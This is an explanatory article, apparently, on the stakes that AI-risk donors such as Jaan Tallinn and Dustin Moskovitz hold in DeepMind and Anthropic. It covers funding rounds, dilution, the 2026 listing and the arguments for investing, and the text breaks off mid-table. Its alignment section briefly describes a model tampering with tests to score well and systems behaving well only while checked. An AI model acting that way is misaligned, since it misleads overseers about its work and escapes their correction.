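# Equity stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic held by AI risk philanthropists

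## The companies, the investors and the size of the stakes

Several of the people who give most to reduce the danger from advanced AI have also owned shares in the companies that build it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from the internet-calling service Skype, invested in DeepMind in the early 2010s and led Anthropic's first large sale of shares in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also bought shares in that sale. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market, at a price that makes a one per cent stake worth more than $10 billion. People who share these donors' fears disagree about whether the purchases did any good, and part of the disagreement depends on who bought shares, when, and for how much.

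### DeepMind, Anthropic and the alignment problem

Both companies are frontier laboratories, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, a system that could learn almost any intellectual task. Few investors took that aim seriously at the time. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

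A group of employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late 2020. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. They founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the company now makes the Claude models.

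This safety research is mostly about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment is difficult because engineers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a very large network of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them to raise the model's score on some measure, such as how highly human raters mark its answers or how often its code passes a test. The model may come to score well by adopting the aim its makers had in mind, or by picking up some other habit that scores just as well. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes tests can learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing correct code.

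When a weak AI system has the wrong aims, its makers usually notice and retrain it. The fear is about systems strong enough that retraining stops working, because they might behave well while people are checking and differently afterwards, or act faster than anyone can supervise. If a system like that controlled much of the economy or of the military's equipment, a mistake in its aims could be impossible to undo.

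Some people who worry about AI risk expect careful companies to solve alignment as they go along. Others, who can be called deep pessimists, believe that advanced AI built on the present course will probably escape human control, whoever builds it. They have much less reason to think that funding a careful company helps.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists on the subject. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment years before any large company did. Through MIRI, Tallinn met many people in the field, including Dario Amodei.

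### The investors as donors

An AI risk philanthropist is a donor who gives substantial money to reduce the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some investors in DeepMind and Anthropic fit that description much better than others.

Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, are the largest givers of the group. They have donated more than $4 billion, over $600 million of it in 2025, according to Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*. Most of the biggest gifts went to global health, including at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium. The AI gifts that Coacci lists are smaller: $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017 and $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers. The couple's foundation is Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises them on grants.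 Although AI safety is a side interest for the couple, the New York Times described Moskovitz in November 2026 as the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to it, as quoted in Jacobine's (2026) *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

Tallinn gives less in total but concentrates on this cause. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and makes most of his grants with the help of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends projects relevant to humanity's long-term survival. He reported making about $51 million in grants in 2024. In 2023, Semafor put his investment portfolio at more than $100 million across more than 100 startups.

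Bankman-Fried was briefly among the most prominent figures in the field. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by that September had committed roughly $160 million to causes that included AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX collapsed two months later, which ended the fund, and he was later convicted of fraud.

Two other investors in Anthropic's first round were also philanthropic donors. The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) is a grant-making foundation particularly concerned with the risk of suffering on a vast scale in the future, including suffering that AI might cause. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gives widely to science and pledged $125 million in 2022 to an AI research programme called AI2050. He is more a philanthropist interested in AI than strictly an AI risk philanthropist. James McClave, an individual who invested in both of Anthropic's early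 rounds, has a much lower public profile than the others.

### How shares in a private company work

A young company that needs money usually holds a funding round, in which it sells new shares to a small group of investors at an agreed price. Companies label successive rounds by letter, so Series A is typically the first substantial one, followed by Series B and Series C. One investor normally leads the round, negotiating the price and terms with the company and, in most cases, investing the most. The others join on the same terms.

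The price determines what share of the company, or stake, each investor gets. Suppose the two sides agree that a company is worth $90 million before the round, and investors put in $10 million. The new cash makes the company worth $100 million, so the investors own 10% of it. Working out a stake therefore requires both the sum invested and the valuation, which private companies often don't disclose.

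When a company issues new shares to other investors, its existing shareholders each own a smaller percentage of it, even if they sell nothing. This is called dilution. If the new shares make up a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, an old stake *s* becomes *s* × (1 − *f*). An investor who starts with 10% and buys nothing in four further rounds, with new shares making up a fifth of the enlarged company each time, ends up with 10% × 0.8⁴, or about 4.1%. The investor may still be much richer, because the company's value may have risen far more than the percentage fell.

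It also matters whom the buyer pays. In a primary purchase, the buyer takes new shares from the company, which can spend the money on staff and computer chips. In a secondary purchase, the buyer takes existing shares from another holder, who keeps the proceeds. Anthropic's stock market listing combined the two. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold about 3.38 million shares for about $280 million. Together they received about $2 billion of the $81.3 billion total, so nearly all the money went to the company. A primary purchase is more awkward for a donor who fears that AI is moving too fast, because it funds the research directly.

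Big early investors often also ask for a seat on the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but has no vote. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board. He took no seat at Anthropic and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted someone who would represent his concerns. Moskovitz was a board observer at Anthropic. Ordinary shares usually carry votes too, but a company can create share classes with more or fewer votes, as Anthropic has done.

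### DeepMind: about one per cent, sold in 2014

Tallinn's investment fund bought shares in DeepMind's Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Accounts of DeepMind's early years often pair Tallinn with Peter Thiel as if the two had financed the company from the start, but Tallinn himself has corrected this, and his fund took no part in the Series A.

Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, invested earlier through his venture firm, Founders Fund. Elon Musk also bought shares before the sale to Google. Both men also donated to work on AI risk. Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, and in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. The sizes of their DeepMind holdings are less well established than Tallinn's.

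Google announced the purchase in January 2014 without giving a price. Press reports at the time gave figures from about $400 million to about $650 million, so Tallinn's stake of about 1% would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million. His fund may have received a different amount, because the 1% is rounded, investors in later rounds often hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before other shareholders get anything, and a buyer may set aside part of the price to keep key staff from leaving. Even with these adjustments, the amount was probably in the millions.

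After its sale in 2014, DeepMind had one owner, and its early backers no longer had shares to vote or sell.

### Anthropic: the rounds of 2021 and 2022

Tallinn had offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but he put no money into OpenAI. Semafor reports that he contacted Amodei immediately when he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to start a company.

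Anthropic announced that its 2021 Series A raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, with participation from McClave, Moskovitz, CERR, Schmidt "and others". The company said it would focus for now on research into making large models more reliable, building tools to see how they work inside, and finding better ways to include human feedback in their development. The amount each investor contributed is not public, and without a confirmed valuation for the round, even the $124 million total cannot be converted into a percentage of the company.

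The Series B followed in 2022. Anthropic then had about 40 employees. Bankman-Fried led the round, and Anthropic listed five further participants. Two of them were Bankman-Fried's close colleagues: Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, who was in charge of engineering at FTX. The other three, Tallinn, McClave and CERR, were buying for a second time. Neither Moskovitz nor Schmidt appeared on the list. The total was $580 million, according to the entry on Anthropic at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. (The same entry records that CERR has since become Polaris Ventures.)

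FTX invested $500 million. If all of it went into this round, FTX supplied about 86% of the money and the other buyers together put in roughly $80 million, which was still a large sum for a company of 40 people. But most of Anthropic's early capital came from FTX, which went bankrupt within months.

FTX failed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that the exchange no longer had. The lawyers who took over its estate sold whatever they could to repay those customers, and the Anthropic shares were among its most valuable assets. The estate sold them in two parts in 2024. The first and larger sale brought in $884 million, which Mathews and Goldman give as the price of the stake, and the second brought in about $450 million a few months later. Together the sales raised about $1.3 billion, some 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Both were secondary sales, so Anthropic got none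 of the money.

| When | Transaction | Donors involved | Total sum | What is known of their stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Early share sales by DeepMind | Thiel, Musk | No firm figure | No firm figure |
| Before 2014 | DeepMind Series B and Series C | Tallinn's fund | Undisclosed | About 1% in the end |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | All of the above, as sellers | $400 million to $650 million, by press reports | 1% comes to $4 million to $6.5 million |
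| 2021 | Anthropic Series A | Tallinn (leader), Moskovitz, CERR, Schmidt, McClave | $124 million | Individual amounts undisclosed |
| 2022 | Anthropic Series B | Bankman-Fried (leader), Ellison, Singh, Tallinn, CERR, McClave | $580 million | FTX put in about $500 million |
| 2024 | FTX's estate sells its Anthropic shares | None | About $1.3 billion | FTX left with nothing |

Much larger investors followed. Google had put in $300 million by the spring of 2023. In March 2025 the venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and a private round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it applied to list its shares (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The donors' money came early, when the company had few other backers, but the 2021 and 2022 rounds together make up only half of one per cent of that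 total. Each later sale of new shares also diluted the stakes of holders who did not buy more.

### The listing of November 2026

A private company joins the stock market by selling shares in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic submitted the required prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to the US securities regulator on 26 October. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The offering was about 980 million shares, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale.

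Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports the same closing price that day but a valuation about $450 billion lower.

The figures probably differ because the two counted different numbers of shares. At $97.17 a share, $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, and $1.3 trillion implies about 13.4 billion. A company's value can be based on the shares that exist today or on a "fully diluted" count, which adds the shares that would be created if employees and others used all their rights to acquire stock. The higher figure is almost certainly the fully diluted one, because Stanciuc's fully diluted valuation of Anthropic, about $1.5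 trillion at the offer price, also implies 18 billion shares.

The listing also diluted the early holders. The public offering and the private sale together came to about 1.3 billion shares, nearly all new, or roughly 7% of the fully diluted total. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic the week before therefore owned about 0.93% afterward.

By the afternoon of 20 November the price had fallen to about $85, and Quiroz-Gutierrez put the company's value at around $1.1 trillion. The price has moved a good deal since, so any figure for the value of an investor's holding applies only to a particular day.

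### What the donors' shares are worth

Forbes's estimate for Tallinn is about $18 billion. If all of that is Anthropic stock, valued at the first day's close, it corresponds to about 185 million shares. The percentage depends on which count of shares goes underneath:

- $18 billion ÷ $1.75 trillion ≈ 1.0% of the company, fully diluted
- $18 billion ÷ $1.3 trillion ≈ 1.4% of the shares that exist today

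Both results are upper estimates, because any part of Tallinn's $18 billion held in other assets should be subtracted before dividing. They would also change if the estimate was made at a different share price. The order of magnitude is still probably right, and it puts Tallinn's stake close to those of the founders. Each of the seven founders has between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the price of 20 November. Amazon and Google have far larger stakes, together worth about $316 billion.

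Tallinn must have spent less than about $204 million in the two rounds, because the Series A raised $124 million, FTX left about $80 million of the Series B to others, and other people also bought in both rounds. If his present holding comes from those rounds and is worth $18 billion, it has grown at least 88-fold, and probably much more.

Tallinn's stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic were each about one per cent. His Anthropic stake is worth, on paper, roughly three or four thousand times the few million dollars he received for his DeepMind shares. DeepMind's investors sold when the company was four years old and had hardly any revenue, whereas Tallinn still held Anthropic shares when that company went public.

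Much less is public about the size of Moskovitz's stake. The New York Times report that Jacobine reproduces gives its value only as billions of dollars at today's prices. It also says that he and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, so they no longer own them personally. Coacci values the transferred stake at $500 million but gives no date for that figure. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion at the time of the transfer, so if the $500 million dates from then, it implies a stake of a little over 0.8%. A valuation from a few months earlier or later would give a quite different result. Neither Moskovitz nor Anthropic has published a percentage.

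The listing does not settle the size of the stakes either. US rules require a prospectus to name the holders of more than 5% of a company's shares, its directors, its senior executives and anyone selling in the offering, so an early investor with 1% and no board seat can go unnamed. The amounts that Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt, McClave and CERR each paid remain undisclosed, as does the size of any sales they made between 2021 and the listing.

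## The case for investing: a voice inside and money that cares

The doners who bought shares in AI companies have mostly given one of two reasons. The first is influence, because an owner hears about plans early, knows the founders and can urge them to be cautious. The second is that if somebody is going to fund the company anyway, it may be better for the money to come from people who worry about the risk. Investors often give both reasons in the same interview, but the reasons depend on different facts, so one can be wrong even if the other is right. Some investors add a third reason, that profits from the shares can pay for safety work.

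### A voice inside

Imagine that a company is deciding whether to release a model that some of its own researchers distrust. Outside critics find out on the day of the release. A shareholder on good terms with the founders might hear a month earlier, while the decision is still open, and can ring the chief executive. For the influence argument to work, this has to happen often enough to matter. Its premises are roughly these:

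1. A few companies will have a large effect on how advanced AI turns out, and this company is one of them.
2. Buying shares gives the investor information and access that an outsider doesn't get.
3. The company's leaders sometimes change a decision because of what the investor tells them.
4. Those changes reduce the danger by more than the investor's money and public backing add to it.

If all four premises are true, buying the shares makes a catastrophe less likely. The third is mostly about persuasion, since an investor with 1% of a company can't outvote the other shareholders. Persuasion depends on whether the founders respect the investor, which buying shares doesn't guarantee.

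Tallinn came closest to the full version at DeepMind, where he had a board seat as well as shares. He told Semafor that he had put money into AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat and hoped to steer it toward safety. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote instead that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn afraid of AI, in which case fear can't have been his reason for investing. But the dates support Tallinn's account. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, and read so many that he wrote his own software to put them in order. The two met in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded.

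Musk wanted less from his shares. In June 2014, five months after Google bought DeepMind, he told CNBC that he hadn't invested in it, or in another AI company called Vicarious, for the return. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he said (Weiss, *Elon Musk*, 2014). In the same interview, he said that people should try to make sure the outcomes of AI are good (Fortune, 2017). Three years later, he gave Vanity Fair much the same reason for investing in DeepMind (AI Business, *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress*, 2017).

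Monitoring a company covers only the first two premises. An investor must also act on what he learns. In 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, which Walter Isaacson's biography, in the extract TIME published, presents as a way to counter Google's growing dominance in AI. Perhaps being a DeepMind shareholder helped him see how fast the field was moving. If so, owning the shares led him to start a competitor, which is very different from persuading DeepMind to be careful.

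### The OpenAI grant: a board seat without shares

The fullest statement of the influence argument comes from Open Philanthropy, which was a donor to OpenAI rather than a shareholder. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in early 2017 and had no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

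Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning that March. It expected general support for OpenAI to do some good on its own, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky would press for alignment research where there was promising work to do, close study of the policy problems AI might bring, and high-quality basic research.

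Open Philanthropy preferred to put $30 million into a leading laboratory, although a safety nonprofit would have spent the money more directly on reducing AI risk. It wanted to be close to the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. If transformative AI came within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead. A place inside a leading laboratory would let it react to whatever happened, whereas a particular research project might address the wrong problem.

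Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI's leaders to listen because they shared its values, not because they needed its money. OpenAI had other significant funders, and Open Philanthropy was comfortable with that because it generally dislikes supplying too much of any organisation's budget. It had at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might make misuse or accidents more likely, but by 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. Shared values are a reasonable basis for friendly advice, but they give a funder little leverage if relations worsen and the organisation can rely on other funders.

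It is also unclear how much the $30 million added. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Karnofsky could presumably have learned a good deal about OpenAI through these relationships, so the grant mainly bought the formal benefits of a vote, board papers and a recognised role in safety decisions.

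Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than money for the seat. If $30 million was not a large sum to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. A funder known for worrying about AI risk had presented OpenAI as a good place to work on it. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement stronger.

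This bears on the fourth premise, because an endorsement can bring a laboratory recruits and goodwill, which speed it up just as money does. Open Philanthropy had hoped for a similar benefit in the other direction, that a tie to a leading laboratory would make safety research look more respectable. Both effects could be real. Hoffman's point also applies to share purchases, and probably with more force to someone who leads a company's first large round, since new recruits and later investors look at who invested first.

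Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance how it would judge its partnership with OpenAI. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and it planned an in-depth review after three years if it considered renewing. The test was sensible, but whether such influence followed, at OpenAI or at the companies whose shares the donors owned, is a separate question.

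### Why Tallinn wanted someone else on Anthropic's board

Tallinn led Anthropic's round, so he could have asked for at least as much there as he had at DeepMind. Instead, he put Luke Muehlhauser forward to represent his concerns. Muehlhauser had run MIRI, so he knew the arguments for pessimism well and could make them in the boardroom without Tallinn.

In 2026 Tallinn gave a second reason for staying off the board. He told Manifold that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. The institute's 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to pause frontier research for six months, suggests what he had in mind. Anthropic did not sign it, and as both a director of Anthropic and a founder of the institute, Tallinn would have been on both sides of the dispute. His two explanations are compatible, and together they show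 that the formal power that makes an insider worth listening to also makes it harder for the insider to campaign in public.

Tallinn had also tried using his position as an owner on a smaller scale. His investment company held just under 9% of Faculty, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. Tallinn separately gave Faculty 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, together worth about $750,000 when given. The money was for research into making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. He told Kahn that methods for explaining a medical AI's decisions might also make it safer to use a system smarter than people. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said the gift had helped the company hire several safety experts.

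In this case a donor-owner got Faculty to do more safety work, but he did so through a separate gift that an outsider could also have offered. Owning 9% of the company may have made the gift easier to offer and to accept, but the argument for buying influence at a frontier laboratory depends on ownership having a much larger effect.

### Displacing money that doesn't care

The second reason doesn't require the investor to persuade anybody. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn told Semafor. Suppose a company is raising $100 million and has plenty of offers. If a worried donor takes $20 million of the round, the company still ends up with $100 million. It can hire the same researchers and buy the same chips, but a fifth of the new shares now belong to someone who cares about the danger. As premises:

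1. The company will raise the money whether or not the careful investor takes part.
2. The round has a fixed size, so careful money keeps careless money out instead of adding to it.
3. The careful owner will behave differently from the investor who lost the place, in a way that lowers the risk.
4. The careful owner keeps the shares long enough for this to matter.

The conclusion is that the purchase lowers the risk with almost no downside, because it barely changes what the company can do. The second premise is usually plausible, since founders limit the size of a round to avoid giving away too much of the company. Whether Anthropic's early money was replaceable in this way depends on the market in 2021.

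The case for investing depends heavily on the third premise. A venture capital firm invests other people's money and usually has to return it within about ten years, so it has reason to push for fast growth and a sale or listing. Tallinn and Moskovitz were investing their own fortunes, and nobody was pressing them for a return. They could do some good by not demanding revenue, even if they said nothing to the founders. Tallinn has since written that Anthropic's founders didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a large part in the early strategy. That supports the premise, but it also suggests that some of the restraint came from the founders and would have existed with other shareholders too.

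A venture firm that misses out on one AI company still has its $20 million, and may well put it into a competitor. Careful investors can therefore improve the ownership of one company while the industry as a whole still has as much money from careless investors as before, or slightly more money overall. The argument holds only if the first company matters more than the one that gets the displaced money.

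The fourth premise has already failed at least twice. At DeepMind, the displacement ended with the sale to Google. At Anthropic, FTX's bankruptcy forced the sale of FTX's shares, so any benefit from having it as a careful investor lasted about two years.

### A safer company at the frontier

The displacement argument assumes that the company will exist regardless. A closely related argument starts from the opposite assumption, that the investor helps to bring a better company into being. Anthropic has described its own existence as "a calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika reproduced in order to mock it. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic reasons, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. An investor who accepts this needs the following to be true:

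1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company exists.
2. The company will be more careful than its competitors, and will stay so when caution costs it money.
3. It can keep up with them, since a company that falls behind has little effect on what the others do.
4. Competitors or governments will copy some of its standards.
5. The benefit outweighs the harm of adding one more competitor to the race.

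Tallinn later recalled having doubts about the last of these when he invested. According to Semafor, he said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but added, "On the other hand, this is proliferation". He meant that another serious competitor could make everyone else hurry.

In 2026 Tallinn told Manifold that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer. The plan depended on having no close competitors. Tallinn said it failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others, because talent and ideas move between the companies and keep them roughly level. Tallinn himself had invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic is less to blame than OpenAI, which had been operating for more than five years when Anthropic began. Still, his account shows how a second careful company can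 remove the lead that the first needs in order to stop and work on safety.

However, caution at one company may spread to others. In 2023 Tallinn praised Anthropic for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and for holding back its chatbot Claude when it could have released it much earlier. In 2026 he was encouraged that Anthropic had delayed Claude Mythos, then its most capable model. He told Manifold that until then the companies had been under pressure to release anything impressive as fast as possible. If one company shows that it can wait, the pressure on the others may ease.

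He also gave a reason competitors might copy the talk about danger. Many AI researchers believe the technology could get out of hand, so a leader who admits the danger has more authority with them, and one who dismisses it has a harder time hiring. Tallinn thought the billions Mark Zuckerberg has spent recruiting AI researchers for Meta were at least some evidence of this. But a company can satisfy recruits by sounding worried. Competition for researchers gives companies a reason to take burdensome precautions only if researchers can tell whether a company is taking them and are willing to leave if it isn't.

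There is a problem with combining the displacement argument and the safer-company argument. An investor whose money was fully replaceable can't claim credit for the company's existence, and an investor whose money made the company possible did not displace anyone. In practice the investor doesn't know which is true. Let *p* be the chance that others would have supplied the same money on the same schedule, let *D* be the good done by having a careful owner in place of a careless one, and let *E* be the overall effect of the company existing at all, which could be good or bad. Then:

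expected benefit = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *E*

Suppose *p* is 90% and *D* is 1, in arbitrary units. *E* is probably much larger in magnitude than *D*, because a whole frontier laboratory changes the future more than one shareholder's conduct does. If *E* is +20, the investment is worth 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. If *E* is −20, it is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the investor has done harm on average, even though the money was very likely replaceable. In that case, *p* has to exceed about 95% before the purchase breaks even. An investor who argues that someone else would have funded the company therefore needs to be nearly certain of it, or else to believe that the company is good for the world.

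### What the other investors said

Moskovitz gave his reason to the New York Times as Anthropic went public. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said, in the report that Jacobine reproduces. He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. He didn't explain there how the investment was supposed to promote safety. His role as a board observer fits the influence argument, but he may just as well have wanted to back a more careful company. He had earlier fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, so a new company whose founders had left OpenAI over similar worries would have been an obvious choice.

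The Center for Emerging Risk Research's reasons for investing are less clear. It began in 2019 as a Swiss nonprofit, was later renamed Polaris Ventures, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists both Anthropic rounds among its past investments without a reason for either. Its grants give some idea of its interests. In 2021, the year of the Series A, it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to a related laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. By the following summer, it had assets of around $200 million. It might have wanted a say at a frontier laboratory because it was worried about conflict involving AI, but it might equally have wanted a good return on its endowment, as most foundations do.

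Bankman-Fried often talked about his motives, but in general terms. According to Fortune (2022), he told journalists that he had gone into finance, and later into cryptocurrency, to earn money and give it away, which effective altruists call earning to give. This explains why he wanted profitable investments, but not why he chose Anthropic over other promising companies. The shares FTX bought carried no votes, so he did not insist on a formal say in the company.

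The trial after FTX's collapse also revealed personal investments in Anthropic. PYMNTS's *It's Not Just FTX* reports that Caroline Ellison put in $10 million of her own, her only personal venture investment, and that Bankman-Fried put in another $80 million, both on top of the $500 million from FTX. These total $590 million, more than the $580 million Anthropic raised in its entire Series B, which also had other investors. Either one of the figures is wrong or some of the money was invested by another route. Ellison's choice suggests that Anthropic was special to her in some way, perhaps because of the company's aims or because she thought it would do well.

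### When the investors gave their reasons

People often explain an old decision in the light of how it turned out, so the date of each explanation matters.

| Decision | Reason given | When the reason was given |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn invests in DeepMind, before 2014 | To steer AI toward safety and displace careless money | April 2023, about ten years later |
| Musk invests in DeepMind, before 2014 | To keep an eye on AI | June 2014, after the sale to Google |
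| Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI, 2017 | A partnership, with a board seat | March 2017, with the grant |
| Tallinn leads Anthropic's Series A, 2021 | To displace careless money | April 2023, two years later |
| Moskovitz and Tuna join the Series A, 2021 | To promote safety | November 2026, five years later |
| Bankman-Fried leads the Series B, 2022 | Earning to give, as a general motive | Over several years, with no specific reference to Anthropic |

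The OpenAI grant is the only case with detailed reasons recorded at the time, and it involved no purchase of shares. Anthropic named its Series A investors in 2021 but did not give their motives. The Series B announcement quotes Daniela Amodei, speaking for the company rather than for Bankman-Fried, on building the culture and governance to develop AI responsibly.

The later statements are still some evidence of the investors' motives. Tallinn's is the most believable, because he gave it while calling the strategy a failure. If he had been inventing a flattering motive, he would probably have chosen one that had worked out better. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign the pause letter. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the companies he had seen, but he was no longer sure that it, or anyone, should be doing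 this work. Moskovitz's statement calls for a little more caution, because he made it on the day the investment became an embarrassment as well as a success, and it distanced him somewhat from the company.

Tallinn's remarks before he invested in Anthropic point partly the other way. In 2018 he said that the organisations he supported were almost entirely nonprofits, because one that aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade some of one for the other. He was also sceptical of companies that promised to do fundamental AI research and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, which he said almost never worked. He was talking mainly about where to give money, and he had already owned part of DeepMind, so he wasn't ruling out all investment. But three years later he led the first funding round of Anthropic, which had more or less the kind of plan he had doubted.

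## The case for keeping the shares to pay for safety work

An investor with no influence over a company can still have a reason to own its shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise sharply, giving the owner more money for safety research when it is most urgent. If AI stalls, the shares will do badly, but the owner will also need the money less. For this to work, the owner has to sell the shares or give them away in time, and find something useful to spend the money on.

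### Mission hedging

Philanthropists call this strategy mission hedging. It means holding assets that gain value in the futures where the holder's cause most needs money. Hauke Hillebrandt presented it in a short talk in London in 2017 and in an essay the following February, *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt 2018). The essay imagines a foundation whose only aim is to prevent dangerous climate change. Such a foundation would normally refuse to own oil shares. But if the world burns more oil than expected, those shares rise while the climate gets worse, so a foundation that owns them has more to spend on the problem. If the world turns to clean energy instead, the foundation loses money that it no longer needs as much.

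The economist Brigitte Roth Tran published a proof of a similar result in 2019. Under fairly weak assumptions, a philanthropist should invest more in a harmful industry than an investor who only wants profit would. The main assumption is that the philanthropist's spending does more good per dollar as the problem gets worse. Michael Dickens pointed out in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* (2022) that the proof shows only that the hedge should be larger than zero, so it could be 1% of a fortune or all of it. He therefore added a charitable mission to the standard model economists use to decide how much of each asset to own.

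Mission-correlated investing, the broader term in Dickens's title, covers any attempt to have more money when money does more good. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, this doesn't always reduce risk, so "hedging" can be the wrong word. If safety money does the most good in futures that are already going fairly well, the strategy improves those futures but leaves the bad ones worse.

### When AI shares beat an index fund

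Suppose a donor has a dollar to invest now and spend on safety later. Each possible future has a probability *p*. An asset turns the dollar into *R* dollars in that future, and each dollar spent on safety there does an amount of good *v*. The asset's score is the sum over all the futures:

score = *p*₁ × *R*₁ × *v*₁ + *p*₂ × *R*₂ × *v*₂ + …

The donor should choose the asset with the higher score. Hillebrandt told a reader that, in theory, this always does more good than trying to earn as much as possible, because a donor wants to maximise the good done, and the amount of money is only part of that.

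Here is an invented example. Fast and slow AI are equally likely. AI shares return 10 times the investment in the fast future and 0.5 times in the slow one, while an index fund, which owns a little of every large company, returns 1.5 times in both. If a safety dollar is worth 1 in both futures, the scores are:

- AI shares: 0.5 × 10 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 5.25
- Index fund: 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.5

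But if AI advances fast, there might be almost no time to use the money well. Researchers need years of training, and a new institute needs a director and staff before it can start work. If a dollar in the fast future is worth only 0.05, AI shares score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the index fund scores about 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79. The table shows how the result changes with the value of a safety dollar in the fast future, with its value in the slow future fixed at 1.

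| Value of a safety dollar if AI is fast | AI shares | Index fund |
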